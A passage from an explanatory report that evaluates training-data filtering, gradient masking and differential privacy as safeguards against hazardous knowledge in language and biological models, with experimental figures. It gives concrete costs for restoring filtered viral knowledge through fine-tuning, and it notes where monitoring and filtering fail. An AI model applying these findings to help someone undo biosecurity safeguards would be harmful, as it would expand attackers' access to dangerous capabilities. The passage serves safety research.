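Selective gradient masking needed 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general performance. It also made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science, though less so than filtering out those subjects. In return, one training run produces two models, one with the hazardous knowledge for trusted users and one without. The model with the hazardous knowledge then needs protection from theft. The experiments were small and measured only how well the models predicted text. Shilov and colleagues expect the method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to hazardous text in the prompt.

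### Relearning gets cheaper as models improve

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested whether a model's progress on permitted text makes withheld material easier to learn. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model without having it predict the names of capital cities, then began training it on those names from different points in its training. Starting from the last three points, the model needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the tokens an untrained model would have needed to learn them. In a second run, the figures were 22%, 12% and 1.1%.

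The researchers tested whether the model had just become better at learning anything. Teaching it a scrambled list that matched countries with the wrong capitals took 12 times as many tokens as teaching it the true list, so it had already picked up something about the real capitals. This was a weaker form of filtering, however, because the names remained in the text the model read.

In another experiment, researchers filtered out whole documents about the programming language Rust, leaving 3% of the usual amount. The resulting model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When the researchers added the documents back, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level.

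Filtering still held up better than unlearning. Chess models that were never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then unlearned it.

A model with a very low score can still relearn quickly. Researchers trained one model on molecules written as text, but not to predict the digit that closes a ring. It gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the researchers lifted the restriction, the probability was 0.36. Auditors therefore need to fine-tune filtered models, as well as unlearned ones, before judging how well they resist relearning.

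### Virus data in biological models

Filtering training data is already the usual safeguard for AI models of DNA and proteins. The training data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein and were scored on how well their ranking of the mutations matched laboratory results (1 is a perfect match). At 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed the score on other proteins.

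That average combines very different results for different virus families. The score fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A developer worried about pandemic flu would have gained almost nothing on this test.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Most of the sequences are public, so collecting them wouldn't be a serious obstacle. The fine-tuned model became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, which is unlikely to matter to an attacker.

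Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens to recover. This seems to contradict Marosi and Antal because the two teams measured different things. Marosi and Antal counted the tokens needed to reach a fixed level of skill, while Maiwald and colleagues counted the tokens needed to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger models learned faster, but they also had a larger gap to close with their unfiltered counterparts. An attacker probably cares more about reaching a useful level of skill than about matching an unfiltered model.

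An attacker may not need data on the virus of interest. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning Evo 2 on viruses from one genus while leaving out one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, the model predicted the missing species as accurately as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. This probably works only for close relatives. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out some virus families and kept others, the model got worse mainly on the missing families, so it hadn't learned much about them from the rest.

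### A proved limit for one sequence

Differential privacy limits what a model can retain from any one piece of its training data, and it comes with a proof. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one sequence, M the training process, which is partly random, and S any set of models it might produce. The guarantee is

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing the sequence hardly changes which model is likely to result. Training achieves this by limiting how much each sequence can adjust the weights, then adding random noise.

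Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, this way from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion for sequences of 1,024 tokens. Ignoring δ, this means that examining the model can change the odds that a sequence was in the training data by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so someone who started at 50% could never become more than 88% sure either way. In terms of mutual information, the model gives someone who already knows all the other sequences at most 2.9 bits about the remaining one, on average.

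Because of that last condition, the guarantee doesn't cover repeated facts, which the model can learn from the other sequences. For k copies of a sequence, ε grows to kε. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, and for seven copies the factor of 7.4 becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is no real protection. Separate documents that state the same fact in different words weaken the guarantee in the same way. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say that the model essentially doesn't know a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply one found in many.

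Test results are consistent with this. Google's researchers gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million training passages, and it completed none from memory. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead chose passages that appear at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model about twice its size.

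The loss of ability is large. The last row of the table, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), gives the average factual accuracy of text the models wrote about science.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
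| Completing everyday scenes (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Accuracy of text about science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Gemma 3 also benefits from a newer training recipe, so private training doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, Google's researchers estimate that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Differential privacy suits personal details that appear once in the training data. It is a poor fit for hazardous biology, because the model would still learn a laboratory technique described in dozens of papers but would not learn a harmless fact mentioned once.

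### Rebuilding what the filter removed

Filtering removes documents that state a fact, but the remaining documents may still together imply it. The filter then works only as long as the model can't infer the fact, and a stronger reasoner might do so from the same data. Drexler's knowledge metering also depends on judging what a system could infer.

In simple cases, models can already infer information that was left out of their training data. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a language model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris from clues scattered across its training documents. Other models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased. They did this without writing out any reasoning.

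Marosi and Antal's chess models came closer to a real filter. Some trained only on games without any checks. When first shown a check, these models ranked the player's actual move above all other legal replies 65–68% of the time, nearly as often as models trained on all games (68–71%). This makes sense, because choosing a good reply to check is mostly like choosing any other good move.

The evidence that filtering holds up is weaker in biology. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its average score for predicting mutations in viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered model never caught up with it.

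In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues, filtering impaired larger models more than smaller ones. This is the best evidence against the idea that models can easily reconstruct what was filtered out. If larger models could readily infer the missing material, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should have shrunk with size. Marosi and Antal also found that the gap grew, even as relearning became easier. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

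How much of the missing information a model can rebuild probably depends on the subject. Nobody could deduce the exact genome of an unfamiliar virus from general biology, but a capable model might work out a missing laboratory step from chemistry and related procedures. None of these experiments tested how much a capable model could rebuild. The largest model trained on filtered data had 7 billion parameters, and none of the filtered models could reason at length, run experiments or learn from failed attempts.

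Rathi and Radford argue that even if a model can rebuild the knowledge, having to work out a hazardous answer step by step gives a monitor much more to detect than recalling it would. This advantage disappears once someone has a copy of the weights.
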